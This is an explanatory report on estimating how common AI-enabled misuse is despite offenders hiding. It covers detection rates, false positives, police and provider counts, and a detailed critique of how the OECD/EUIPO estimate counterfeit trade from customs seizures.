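# Measuring how common AI-enabled misuse is when offenders hide

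## Why detected cases do not show how common an offence is

AI-enabled misuse is harmful or illegal conduct in which the offender used an AI system. A fraudster clones a grandchild's voice, a hacker has a chatbot write malicious code, a pupil runs a classmate's photograph through an app that undresses her. Police forces, AI companies and researchers publish counts of such cases. The people responsible try to stay hidden, however, so a count takes in only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Criminologists call the remainder the "dark figure" of crime. The relation between the count and the reality fits on one line:

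*recorded cases = real cases × detection probability + false positives*

The detection probability is the chance that someone finds and records a real case. False positives are innocent cases that someone counted as misuse. An agency that announces 1,000 cases has supplied the left-hand side and nothing on the right, and very different combinations on the right produce the same 1,000:

| Real cases | Detection probability | False positives | Recorded cases |
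|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 16,000 | 5% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 95,000 | 1% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 50% | 900 | 1,000 |

The total alone is not enough to distinguish these rows. Rearranging the identity gives real cases as recorded cases minus false positives, all divided by the detection probability. An estimator therefore needs the number of false positives and the detection probability from a source other than the count.

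For burglary, survey data make it possible to estimate the true number of offences from police records. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) combines police counts for ten North Carolina cities with the reporting rate from a national household survey, which asks victims whether they told the police. In 2009 victims had reported 57.3% of residential burglaries, so 1,000 recorded burglaries imply about 1,745 real ones. The paper gives a range of 1,658 to 1,870 to allow for the survey's sampling error and for a rule that leaves a burglary out of the count when a more serious crime occurred with it. Even this range is optimistic, because the survey's margin covers only sampling error in the national rate. A city's rate may differ from the national one, and the paper itself argues that distrust of the police varies from place to place. The calculation also does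 not account for false positives.

Fraud is much harder to estimate than burglary, because the estimate divides the number of reports by a small reporting rate. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony to Congress by the US government's audit office, cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. It also cites a study in which about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints body. A thousand reports would imply roughly 6,700 frauds at 15% and 20,000 at 5%. The two studies measured different frauds and different kinds of complaint, but an estimate still requires choosing a rate. A margin of 3.3 percentage points changed the burglary estimate by about 6% either way. Around a detection probability of 5%, the same margin would give a range of 12,000 to 59,000 frauds.

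### The terms

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and can see how its customers use it. If a provider has a million accounts, fraudsters might hold 500 of them.

Prevalence is the share of a stated total that involves the misuse, here 0.05% of accounts. The number of new cases covers only those that began in a given period, such as 60 accounts that turned to fraud in March. The rate depends on the total used as the denominator. If each fraudulent account sends ten times as many messages as other accounts, fraudsters hold 0.05% of accounts but send about 0.5% of messages. In figures collected by Brame and colleagues, Wilmington's recorded burglary rate in 2009 was nearly 13% higher than Charlotte's per head of population. Per household, the two rates were almost the same, at about 25.9 per 1,000, because Wilmington's households are smaller.

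Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test catches. A filter that flags 450 of the 500 fraudulent accounts has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that the test passes. At a specificity of 99%, the filter also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 honest accounts. The provider's list would then hold 10,445 names, fewer than one in twenty of them fraudsters, and anyone who took the list as a minimum would overstate the number of fraudulent accounts about twentyfold. Recorded cases are a minimum only where false positives are few or someone has removed them, though people often treat them as one.

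Police keyword searches can miss AI-enabled offences and count offences that did not involve AI. Dorset Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2025) describes how an analyst searched the notes on sexual-image offences for words such as "AI" and "deepfake" because the force's system had no marker for AI. The search found 45 offences between September 2023 and June 2025, 35 of them involving indecent images of children. It would have missed an offence if the officer wrote only "fake picture", and it would have counted one if the notes recorded a victim's mistaken guess that AI was involved.

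Selection bias is the distortion that results when the thing being studied affects which cases get onto a list. For example, a list of banned accounts over-represents careless fraudsters. The standard remedy is to examine a random sample. In *Incidents Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Police Service of Northern Ireland declined to say how many crimes had involved AI, because its system has no field for it and checking all 267,000 recorded crimes by hand would take around 22,000 hours, or about five minutes a file. At that rate, checking 1,000 randomly chosen files would take some 82 hours. This would give a usable estimate of the share involving AI, but only among crimes the police had recorded, and only as far as the files mention AI.

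### What hiding does to the count

Statisticians can often correct for missing data. If a postal strike loses a tenth of the questionnaires, the rest still resemble the whole. If young men answer less often than other people, analysts can give more weight to those who did answer, because the census shows how many young men there are. Neither approach works for hidden offences, because whether a case is missing depends on how well the offender hid it, and no census records offenders' skill at hiding. Suppose 1,000 careless offenders each run a 20% risk of detection and 10,000 skilled ones each run a 0.1% risk. About 210 people will be detected, 200 of them careless, although only one offender in eleven is careless. Studying those 210 cases more closely would mostly add detail about careless offenders.

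Detection also depends on where the authorities look. In May 2020, during the coronavirus lockdown, police in England and Wales recorded 20,687 drug offences, 44% more than in May 2019. The Office for National Statistics attributed the rise to "proactive police activity" (ITV News, *Rise in drug crime during coronavirus lockdown, figures show*, 2020). Drug possession has no victim to report it, so the number of recorded offences depends on police activity. Victim surveys, the usual check on police figures, also leave out such offences (Haverkamp, 2020). Some AI-enabled misuse similarly goes unreported, such as when someone makes a wholly synthetic abuse image and keeps it on his own computer.

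Better recording can make crime appear to rise even when it is falling. Police in England and Wales recorded 4.2 million crimes in 2014/15 and 6.1 million in 2019/20, and the total has risen since. LBC reports that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) largely attributes the increase to better recording. The ONS's survey of victims, in its figures to June 2026, shows that crime against individuals and households has generally fallen over the past decade, with fraud a notable exception. The ONS calls the police numbers "better indicators of police activity than crime trends".

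A count that misses most cases can still show whether an offence is rising or falling, but only if the proportion it misses stays the same, according to *Bad data, worse predictions*, from the British security research centre CREST. That proportion may have changed in Charlotte, where recorded residential burglaries fell 13%, from 7,305 in 2010 to 6,352 in 2011. The share of burglaries that victims reported nationally also fell, from 59% to 52%. Brame and colleagues estimate that the real number of burglaries in Charlotte was 11,742 to 13,396 in 2010 and 11,496 to 13,236 in 2011, so it could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. In Asheville, recorded burglaries rose 21%, and that rise holds up under the same method because the estimated ranges for the two years do not overlap. A trend in detected cases can therefore reflect a real change in offending, but it has to be larger than any plausible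 change in detection could produce.

AI is changing the probability of detection on both the offenders' side and the detectors' side. On the offenders' side, the important development is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, where the maker cannot see how they are used. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests in which 14 text models received requests for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Only 5 to 7% of the responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The tests did not measure which models criminals choose, but they suggest that the most useful help is available where no provider can monitor it. If a provider polices its own service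 more strictly, its more capable offenders may move to open-weight models, and its count of banned accounts would then fall while the misuse continued.

People are learning to suspect AI. British victims who mentioned suspected AI in their reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, lost an estimated £0.69 million in 2023 and £4.55 million in 2024. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister who released the figures warned that people making reports will not always know whether AI played a part and that nobody can independently verify it. The increase could come from more AI-enabled fraud, more newspaper stories about cloned voices, or a few large losses.

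### Counterfeit goods and AI misuse as measurement problems

Customs officials and economists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. The best-known estimate of world trade in counterfeits comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which extrapolates from customs seizures. Many people who buy a fake watch know what it is and will not report the seller, just as the buyer of a phishing kit will not report its author. In both fields, most of the data come from enforcement, so they reflect inspectors' priorities. Some of those who publish the numbers also have a financial or reputational interest in them. Brand owners gain from a large figure for counterfeits, security firms sell protection against AI-enabled attacks, and an AI company may want to look vigilant without its product looking dangerous. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in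 cybercrime communities, observes that AI companies and security vendors generally do not release the data behind their reports, which makes it hard to check whether these interests have affected the numbers.

Trade data have an advantage over data on AI misuse because they include a denominator. Importers declare goods and customs offices add up the declarations, so an economist can compare seizures of shoes with total imports of shoes. Nobody keeps a comparable total for the world's use of AI, let alone for all the frauds in which AI might have played a part.

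A customs officer opens only a small fraction of containers, but an AI provider can log what its customers ask and what the model answers, then draw a random sample from those logs. Outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish, although the UK AI Security Institute says in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* that it also searches anonymised, openly available usage data for signs of misuse. Each company's logs cover only its own service, and the maker of an open-weight model receives no logs when the model runs on a private machine. Maras, in *AI crime*, a January 2026 paper for UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute, describes a criminal tool called Xanthorox that purportedly runs on its developer's own servers and offline, which makes it harder to trace.

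Counterfeit goods and AI-enabled fraud also leave different evidence. A brand's owner can examine the stitching on a seized handbag. A phone call made with a cloned voice leaves the victim's memory of it and perhaps a bank transfer, and the victim may never learn that the voice was cloned. There is also no genuine article to compare the call with, because whether a fraud counts as AI-enabled depends on how much the AI must have contributed. Anyone making an estimate has to state where they set that threshold.

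### Who needs the number

Maras says "we don't really know" how pervasive AI crime is, because countries share no categories, criteria or system for collecting the data. Public knowledge therefore consists mostly of court cases, press releases and news reports. The UK AI Security Institute says fraud is also hard to measure, because offenders deliberately conceal it and reports do not always name the model involved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, most of the evidence researchers have on harm from AI-generated content comes from incident databases, not systematic measurement. The study of cybercrime communities found no community-wide empirical research on their adoption of AI, and it cautions that a striking case may show only a criminal trying out a new tool.

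Governments are spending and legislating in the meantime. An MP quoted by Westminster Brief put Britain's fraud strategy for 2026 to 2029 at £250 million, and Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026) records a minister's answer giving more than £30 million for a new Online Crime Centre. Both are meant for fraud in general. How much of the money should go on AI depends on the share of fraud that involves it, and the government told Parliament in December 2025 that it had no estimate of the full cost of AI-enabled fraud. Parliament has also made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025) records. A legislature can reasonably ban such conduct without knowing how common it is, but it needs estimates from before and after the ban to judge whether it worked.

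GAO recommended that the FBI and two consumer agencies work together on a single national estimate of scams, including unreported ones. The FBI declined, arguing that diverting investigators to statistics would be a poor use of public funds and that agencies with a statistical or consumer mandate were better placed to do the work. The second argument has merit, since an investigating agency's files are the enforcement data that need correcting. But without an estimate, no one can tell whether investigations are reducing scams. GAO cites Australia as a success, where the government credits a new anti-scam centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses between 2022 and 2023, but that figure depends on victims' willingness to report as well as on the scams themselves.

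AI companies also need to know how common misuse is, so that they can estimate the expected harm from a model. The largest companies publish safety frameworks that say how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, and they base those thresholds largely on what the model can do in tests. But test results don't show how many people try to misuse the model or how many of them would have succeeded without it, and a company can't learn either from a detected case that ended in a ban.

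## How the value of counterfeit trade is estimated from customs seizures

Customs officers, too, know only about the cases they find. Economists at the OECD have used customs seizures since 2008 to estimate how many fakes get through. Since 2016 they have done so with the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the agency that registers EU trade marks. Their latest estimate, in OECD/EUIPO's *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025* (2025), is that counterfeit and pirated goods worth about $467 billion, or 2.3% of world imports, crossed borders in 2021. The figure leaves out illegal downloads and fakes that never cross a border.

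The economists use seizures to give each product and each country of origin a risk score. They then convert the scores into dollars using one figure from outside the seizure data, their estimate that 27% of shoes from China are fake, which they call the fixed point. They can't just divide the value of seizures by the detection probability, because nobody knows that probability for the world's borders. The annex to the report gives every formula, and the calculation is simple enough to follow by hand.

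The estimate uses import statistics from a United Nations database to which 171 economies report, and almost 297,000 seizure records for 2020 and 2021 from the World Customs Organization, the European Commission and the US government. The economists sort both into the 96 chapters of the Harmonised System, the international code for traded goods, in which chapter 64 is footwear and chapter 87 is vehicles.

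### From seizures to risk scores

For each customs service *i*, the economists calculate the share of its seizures, by value, that falls into product chapter *k*. They write this share as γ(i,k). They then average the shares across all the services, with a weight ω(i) that is larger for countries that import more of the goods counterfeiters copy:

*Γ(k) = sum over all services of ω(i) × γ(i,k)*

Next they divide by s(k), the product's share of world imports of such goods. The result is the "counterfeiting factor":

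*CP(k) = Γ(k) ÷ s(k)*

A factor of 1 means that a product makes up the same share of seizures as of trade, and a factor of 30 means that its share of seizures is thirty times its share of trade.

The economists assume that products with high factors really do contain more fakes. They also assume that low factors may be too low, because customs may find some goods easier to recognise or may look for them harder. To raise the low factors relative to the high ones, they add 1 and take the natural logarithm:

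*cp(k) = ln(CP(k) + 1)*

Finally, they treat these values as if they came from a normal distribution (a bell curve) cut off at zero. A product's score, P(k), is the proportion of that distribution below its value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

An invented example shows the effect of each step. Suppose two customs services, North and South, have weights of 60% and 40%, and the transformed factors of all products have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

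| | Shoes | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Share of North's seizures | 40% | 2% |
| Share of South's seizures | 20% | 7% |
| Weighted average, Γ | 32% | 4% |
| Share of world imports, s | 1% | 20% |
| Counterfeiting factor, CP | 32 | 0.2 |
| ln(CP + 1) | 3.50 | 0.18 |
| Score, P | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Relative to trade, customs seized shoes 160 times as heavily as machinery, but the score for shoes is only about 17 times as high. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, doubling the shoes' share of seizures would raise their score only from 0.993 to 0.999, while doubling machinery's share would nearly double its score, from 0.06 to 0.11.

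The economists repeat the procedure for countries of origin, giving each country *j* a score P(j). An "origin" may be where the fakes were made or a port they passed through. In 2020–21 Hong Kong, Türkiye, Lebanon, Syria, Andorra and Albania all scored 1, and China scored 0.996. Andorra can rank above China because the score compares a country's share of seizures with its share of trade, and Andorra exports very little.

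### From scores to dollars

To score a particular trade flow, such as shoes from Türkiye, the economists multiply the product's score by the country's score. They then multiply by the fixed point, written α, and by the value of imports in that flow, M(j,k). Adding up all the flows gives the total:

*value of fakes = α × sum over all flows of P(j) × P(k) × M(j,k)*

The fixed point multiplies the whole sum, so the estimated total is exactly proportional to it. A fixed point of 27% gives a total of $467 billion for 2021. With the same seizure records, 13.5% would give about $234 billion, and 10%, the figure the OECD used in 2008, would give $173 billion.

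The rest of the formula is an average risk score for world trade, weighted by the value of imports. The published totals imply that this average was about 0.085 in 2021, since 27% of 0.085 is 2.3%. Seizures affect the estimate only through this average, which uses them only as shares. If every customs service seized ten times as much of everything, the shares would stay the same and so would the $467 billion estimate. The estimate would also barely change if counterfeiters doubled their sales of every product from every country. A change in the mix of fakes can affect the estimate, but a change in their overall number would do so only if somebody revised the fixed point.

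Much of the estimated total can come from trade with low risk scores. Suppose the world imports $50 billion of goods with a combined score of 1 and $1,000 billion with a combined score of 0.1. The high-risk flow contributes 27% of $50 billion, or $13.5 billion, and the low-risk flow contributes 2.7% of $1,000 billion, or $27 billion. The low-risk flow therefore makes up two thirds of the $40.5 billion total. If its score were 0.05, the total would fall by a third to $27 billion, although the fixed point and everything known about the high-risk goods would be unchanged. A customs service makes few seizures in low-risk flows, so the scores there are based on the least evidence.

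The logarithm raises the estimated total because the top of the scale is fixed at 27%, so any step that brings the other scores closer to the top adds to the total. In the invented example, a score proportional to the counterfeiting factor would put the counterfeit share of machinery at 0.17%, even from the riskiest country. The logarithm and the bell curve raise this to about 1.5%, nine times as much. The economists justify the adjustment by the likely under-detection of low-risk goods, which is a reasonable concern, but its size isn't based on any measurement of under-detection.

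The seizure values are also uncertain, because customs can value a fake Rolex at its asking price or at the price of a real one. *Trade in Counterfeit and Pirated Goods* (OECD/EUIPO, 2016) found fake Rolexes valued at anything from $5 to $20,000 in the data. It concluded that US customs recorded the price of the genuine article and that other services mostly recorded the declared price. It argued that this inconsistency could change only the relative position of industries, not the total, because the scores are relative. The two-flow example contradicts that argument, because changing relative scores changes the total when the scores apply to different amounts of trade.

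Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a country's risk relative to other countries is the same for everything it sells, so a seizure of Turkish T-shirts raises the score of Turkish cars. On the published averages for 2020–21, the method implies that 27% of tobacco from Andorra is counterfeit, marginally more than the figure for shoes from China. The implied share is 16% for electrical machinery and electronics from China and 9% for vehicles from Türkiye, although the vehicle category (chapter 87) includes new cars that manufacturers ship from their own plants. The OECD and EUIPO acknowledge that the assumption ignores specialisation and introduces bias. They accept it because seizures are too sparse to score every pair of product and country directly, and scoring the two separately lets them cover far more of world trade.

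The published tables appear to contain errors. Bangladesh scores 1 as a source of fake clothing in the main text but 0.06 in the annex, where a block of values seems to have shifted by one row. Watches made up 23% of the value of all seizures, more than any other product, and both watches and toys score about 1 in the EU table, yet neither is among the twenty highest-scoring products in the world table. The errors may be confined to the tables, but outsiders cannot rerun the calculation to check, because most customs offices keep their operational data confidential.

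### Where the 27% comes from

For its 2008 study, the OECD first set a fixed point of 10%. It chose this figure by starting from assumptions and debating them with representatives of industry and enforcement agencies, which it later described as the best available approach given the poor data. This gave a ceiling on counterfeit trade of about $100 billion for 2005, as quoted by the financial journalist Felix Salmon, a critic of the study. The OECD added that statistical uncertainty in the scores meant the ceiling could be lower, or as high as $200 billion. Salmon objected that the OECD had reached the larger number by guessing the worst rate of counterfeiting, without empirical data, and then doubling the result.

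For the 2016 study, the economists held structured, confidential interviews with customs officials and settled on 27% for footwear from China. This was 2.7 times the earlier figure, and that change alone would have raised the 2008 baseline from $100 billion to $270 billion. The economists also changed other parts of the method. For example, they stopped using assumptions to convert numbers of seizures into values, and they began calculating scores separately for each year. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the 2008 estimate of up to 1.9% of world imports and the 2016 estimate of 2.5% is due to growth in counterfeiting.

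In 2019 the economists checked the 27% with a focus group and with customs officials from several EU countries, who confirmed it. According to the OECD, fakes reached that share of the footwear that some EU members imported from China in some years, which does not imply that 27% of Chinese footwear is counterfeit on average. The economists wrote that the resulting totals refer to the "upper possible limit" of the trade.

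The 2025 edition describes the fixed point in two ways. In the annex, it is still a maximum rate. The chapter that presents the $467 billion total instead cites enforcement officials as saying that about 27% of footwear shipments from China are counterfeit. A reader of that chapter would take 27% as the ordinary rate and $467 billion as the most likely total. If 27% is the highest rate that a few countries saw in a few years, the ordinary rate is lower and the total should be reduced in proportion.

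The word "shipments" is also a problem, because the formula multiplies the fixed point by the value of imports. Suppose 73 containers of genuine shoes arrive, each worth $100,000, along with 27 parcels that each hold one fake pair worth $100. Fakes are then 27% of the shipments but 0.04% of the value. Real trade is less lopsided, but fake shoes mostly travel in tiny consignments. About 90% of footwear seizures in 2020–21 contained fewer than ten items, and two thirds contained a single item. If an official estimated the rate by thinking about parcels, it would be far too high for the formula.

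It is also unclear which consignments the 27% figure covers. The OECD economists say the fixed point must come from information other than seizures because seizure data are biased. But customs officers learn about fakes mainly by opening consignments that look suspicious. If 27% is the proportion of fakes among the consignments they open, the proportion among all consignments will be lower. The interviews are confidential, so nobody outside the project can check which consignments the officials meant.

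### The published series

The estimates for different years look like a time series, and newspapers and officials use them as one.

| Year of trade | Estimate | Share of world imports | Average score implied by a 27% fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $461 billion | 2.5% | 0.093 |
| 2016 | $509 billion | 3.3% | 0.122 |
| 2019 | $464 billion | 2.5% | 0.093 |
| 2020 | just under $320 billion | 2.0% | 0.074 |
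| 2021 | $467 billion | 2.3% | 0.085 |

The OECD's 2019 *Trends in Trade in Counterfeit and Pirated Goods* concluded from the first two rows that counterfeiting had grown very significantly while world trade was sluggish. The fixed point was 27% in both years, however, so the growth came from the scores and the mix of imports, not from a higher measured rate of fakes in Chinese shoes. The formula gives the same result whether counterfeiters moved into more products and countries between 2013 and 2016 or customs started to find fakes in more of the places where they already were.

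A rise in seizures can reflect more counterfeiting or more inspection, and it is hard to tell which. In the scores for EU imports, the chapter for "other made-up textile articles", which includes face masks, went from almost zero in 2017–19 to about 0.2 in 2020–21. The OECD/EUIPO economists read this as counterfeiters adapting to the pandemic, which is plausible, but customs officers also had good reason in 2020 to inspect masks they might have let through a year earlier. Single seizures can also have a large effect. Two consignments, one of nearly 30,000 items and one of nearly 10,000, were enough to make Brazil one of the two leading sources of fake cosmetics by seized value.

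Counterfeits' share of world imports is also a flawed measure of trends because it depends on the price of oil and ore. The economists point out that trade grew strongly in 2021 and 2022 mainly because mining products became more expensive, and that hardly anyone counterfeits those. Higher oil prices raise the total value of imports, so the share of fakes falls even if the trade in fake handbags stays the same.

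Small changes in the estimated total are not meaningful. It rose by $3 billion, or about 0.6%, between 2019 and 2021, but using a fixed point of 27.2% instead of 27% would have made as large a difference, and interviews cannot measure the rate that precisely. The economists give no margin of error for the $467 billion estimate. New estimates are also slow to arrive, because customs data generally become available every three years, according to the OECD. The latest data cover 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had distorted the trade.

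The OECD presents its estimates sometimes as an upper limit and sometimes as a best guess. The 2019 edition gives "up to" $461 billion for 2013 and "up to" 3.3% of world trade for 2016. The foreword to the 2025 edition gives "up to 2.3%", but its summary values the trade at "approximately" $467 billion. The press release, OECD's *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025), omits "up to", but a later OECD report on links between fakes and forced labour puts the trade at up to $467 billion a year. Journalists tend to drop the qualification, as in Maritime Professional's headline *Fakes Make Up 3.3% of Global Trade* (2019).

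### Which way the biases push

The total can't be treated as an upper limit. Choosing a high fixed point raises it, but the seizure data contain several other errors, many of which lower it.

| Source of bias | What it does | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Some fakes are easier to spot | Hard-to-spot goods score too low | Usually down |
| Customs target certain countries | Other countries score too low | Usually down |
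| Large brands help customs | Fakes of small firms' products score too low | Unclear |
| Fakes travel in small parcels | Customs miss more of them | Down |
| Counterfeiters assemble fakes near the buyer | Finished goods never cross a border | Down |
| Some countries do not enforce | They may receive more fakes than the scores imply | Down |
| Goods pass through several countries | One consignment can count more than once | Up |
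| One fake makes a whole chapter "sensitive" | Goods that nobody copies receive a score | Up |
| The fixed point is a maximum | Every flow is scaled to a bad year | Up |

The first two effects usually lower the total because shares must add up to 100%. If customs become very good at spotting fake handbags, the handbags' share of seizures rises and every other product's share falls. Handbags already have the maximum score of 1, so the total falls. The logarithm counters this by raising the low scores, but it could correct too little or too much because nobody has measured how many hard-to-spot fakes customs miss.

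Brand owners strongly influence what customs find. *Measuring IPR infringements in the internal market* (Hoorens, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) cites a European Commission report that right holders had prompted about 80% of EU seizures. It also cites the US International Trade Commission's point that customs act only on brands registered with them, and many owners never register. A customs official told the OECD/EUIPO economists that help from large corporations may make officers less effective at finding fakes of smaller firms' products. This could raise or lower the estimated total, depending on which products the small firms make and how much trade those products account for.

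Parcels are difficult for customs because there are so many of them and the paperwork is poor. Senders describe the contents as "stuff" or "daily necessities", and air cargo facilities have no equipment for screening small packages inside larger loads. In 2020–21, post accounted for 58% of seizures and sea freight for only 2%, but each accounted for 18% of the seized value. The scores use value, so thousands of intercepted parcels can count for no more than a few containers. Counting seizures gives a different picture. *OECD/EUIPO Study on "Dangerous Fakes" Is a Missed Opportunity*, a post on the technology-industry blog Project DISCO, criticises a related study on this ground. Online sales made up 60% of seizures of dangerous fakes bound for the EU but only 11% of the seized value. Both figures are correct, but online marketplaces have an interest in citing the smaller one.

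Local assembly is a newer problem. Counterfeiters ship unbranded components and labels separately, then assemble the product in or near the country where they will sell it. About 20% of seizures in 2020–21 involved packaging, labels or authentication features such as holograms. A roll of labels has a low recorded value at customs, although it may be enough for thousands of bottles of fake shampoo. The economists believe seizure data therefore understate fakes of fertilisers, cosmetics, toys, food and medicines. Local assembly also puts some of the trade outside the scope of the estimate, since a bottle filled and labelled in the country of sale never appears among its imports.

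Countries that do not look for fakes at their borders contribute no seizures to the data. The economists fill the gap by assuming that a given product or origin carries the same risk of counterfeiting whatever the destination. They argue that counterfeiters probably prefer markets where the risk of seizure is low, so the true value of the trade may be higher than the estimate.

The total could be too high or too low, because it combines a fixed point that is probably too high with scores that are probably too low in places. Nobody has measured either error, so they might roughly cancel, or one might be several times as large as the other.

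### The case for the method, and two reviews of it

In 2019 the OECD described working out the true total as currently impossible, because the trade is secret and customs data are confidential, and offered the ceiling as a substitute. Loren Yager, director for international affairs and trade at the US Government Accountability Office, had earlier reported that OECD officials told the office that obtaining reliable data was the hardest part of such work. The method's strengths are that it covers almost all of world trade under one set of rules, that its formulas are public, and that the 2016 revision removed some of the weaker assumptions of 2008. The economists emphasise the relative scores, which can help a customs service decide where to look. *Trends in Trade in Counterfeit and Pirated Goods* states that these scores provide no information about the absolute size of the trade.

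The relative scores are easier to defend than the total, but they come from the same seizures. A country whose goods customs officers target will look risky, which gives them a reason to target it again. The scores are most useful where officers have inspected widely enough that a low score means they looked and found little.

The most detailed published review of the method is the one Hoorens and colleagues at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, wrote for the European Commission. It went through RAND's own peer review rather than a journal's. Hoorens and colleagues found nearly 250 publications on counterfeiting and piracy and analysed 80 in detail. Of these, only the OECD's 2008 study tried to cover a large sample of countries and every affected sector. They credited it with linking seizures to trade statistics and with being open about its assumptions.

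They objected to the assumptions themselves. The fixed point of 10% was explicit but, in their words, "not well motivated". The OECD had assumed that the mix of counterfeit products was the same in every country, although prices and incomes differ. It had also added 5% to every score for fakes that customs had not recorded, without evidence that the correction was the same for each product and country. Customs in only 13 countries could report seizures in the standard six-digit product codes. The 2016 edition replaced the 10% figure, and the economists later relaxed the 5% rule. The method still uses a single fixed point for the whole world and assumes that a product's risk does not vary with its destination.

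The same review describes how Frontier Economics, a consultancy, updated the OECD's $250 billion figure in 2011 for an International Chamber of Commerce campaign. The consultancy assumed that between 25% and 75% of the rise in seizures, relative to imports, reflected a real rise in counterfeiting. The OECD formula does not use the volume of seizures, so the update reintroduced the assumption that more seizures mean more fakes. The consultancy also applied the OECD's scores to goods that countries produce and consume at home, which the OECD had not done because the scores came from border data.

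Hoorens and colleagues concluded that no reliable or accepted method existed for producing annual figures for all products in all countries. They recommended accurate studies of particular products, at least at first, over broad coverage. They proposed estimating the sales that brand owners lose in specific markets. This method would depend on companies sharing commercial data, and they said it needed further testing.

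Two years later the UK Intellectual Property Office commissioned a second review, from a team led by the University of Hertfordshire. In *Measuring Infringement of Intellectual Property Rights*, Collopy, Bastian and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on copyright, trade marks, patents and designs, and found that much of it disclosed too little about its methods or data to be a reliable basis for policy. On counterfeits, they noted that seizures reflect only a fraction of infringements and called the usual mixture of seizure data and occasional surveys "less than ideal". They proposed combining seizure data with test purchases and regular surveys of consumers, producers and retailers.

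Collopy and colleagues would still use enforcement records to count the largest cases directly, and surveys for the rest. A few large operators are responsible for much of the value of infringement. A survey of a few thousand people will probably miss all of them, while customs and the courts are more likely to have them on file. Fraud is similarly uneven, so an estimate of losses to AI-enabled fraud could combine records and surveys in the same way.

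Measuring the fixed point would be the quickest way to improve the estimate, but neither review did so. If customs opened 1,000 consignments of Chinese shoes chosen at random and found that 27% were fake, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. That error alone would put the 2021 total between roughly $420 billion and $515 billion, provided the sample measured value as well as the number of consignments. If customs found 9% instead, the total would be $156 billion.

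## Deciding what to count as AI-enabled misuse

A rate of 27% means something different as a share of parcels than as a share of value, and rates of AI-enabled misuse also depend on what is counted. An estimator has to choose a unit, a total to divide by, a period, a place, and how much AI must contribute to an offence for it to be included.

### Units and totals

The unit can be an account, a conversation, a message, an attack, a victim or a sum of money. Suppose that five gangs use a provider's AI to clone voices and trick people into sending money, and that one month in their country looks like this:

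| Unit | The five gangs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs committing fraud | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Scam calls | 100,000 | 2 million | 5% |
| Victims of fraud | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| Money lost to fraud | £4 million | £50 million | 8% |
| Conversations with the provider's AI | 50 | 100 million | 0.00005% |

The five gangs make far more calls than other gangs, so their share of calls is ten times their share of gangs. Their calls succeed less often, which lowers their share of victims to 2%. But each victim loses £20,000 on average, against about £4,700 for victims of other frauds, so the gangs take 8% of the money. A newspaper could correctly report that AI is behind 8% of fraud losses while the provider correctly reports that one conversation in two million involves fraud.

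The provider's figure in the last row is so much smaller because it is the share of AI use that involves fraud, while the first four rows give the share of fraud that involves AI. A provider can truthfully say that almost none of its customers are criminals, but a tiny share of 100 million conversations can still account for a large share of some crime. A person who wants to know their own risk needs the number of victims as a share of the population. With 50 million adults in the country, 200 victims in a month is four per million.

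The right unit depends on who will use the estimate. A bank deciding whether to pay for call screening needs the share of losses involving AI, and a police force planning arrests needs the number of gangs. Message counts are the easiest to misread, because one offender with a script can send a million emails, so the total may reflect that person's activity more than that of offenders in general.

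Real figures diverge in the same way. US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a national tip line run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to TechStory, OpenAI filed 947 reports covering 3,252 items in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 items in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold and items 23-fold. The average report went from more than three items to about one, so part of the rise in reports may only reflect a change in how OpenAI grouped items.

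Neither the number of reports nor the number of files equals the number of victims. Companies sent the tip line 29.4 million images in 2025, fewer than half of them unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

The choice of period can distort a comparison even when every count is correct. Senator Ossoff's office, in *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (2026), announced a 3,100% increase in AI-related tips passed to investigators in Georgia. The tips numbered 14 in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first quarter of 2026, so the announcement compared a full year with three months. At that pace, 2026 would bring about 1,800 tips, a rise of more than 12,000% from 2023. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) makes a similar comparison.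 The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose analysts assess suspected abuse material, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, which is 40% more than in the whole of 2025 and nearly three times as many per month.

The Georgia figures also show why the place matters. NCMEC can send a tip to a state only if the company says where the user was. In 2025, 9% of its reports concerned users in the United States, 77% concerned users abroad and 14% had no known origin. NCMEC says several companies, including X.AI, improved their reports in early 2026, which let it refer more of them to police. Some of Georgia's additional tips may therefore be cases that would not have reached any state before.

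### A ladder of AI involvement

The estimator's remaining choice is how closely AI must be involved before a case counts. The possibilities form a ladder with four rungs:

| Rung | A case counts if | Example from fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A record of the case refers to AI | A victim tells the police that the caller "sounded like AI" |
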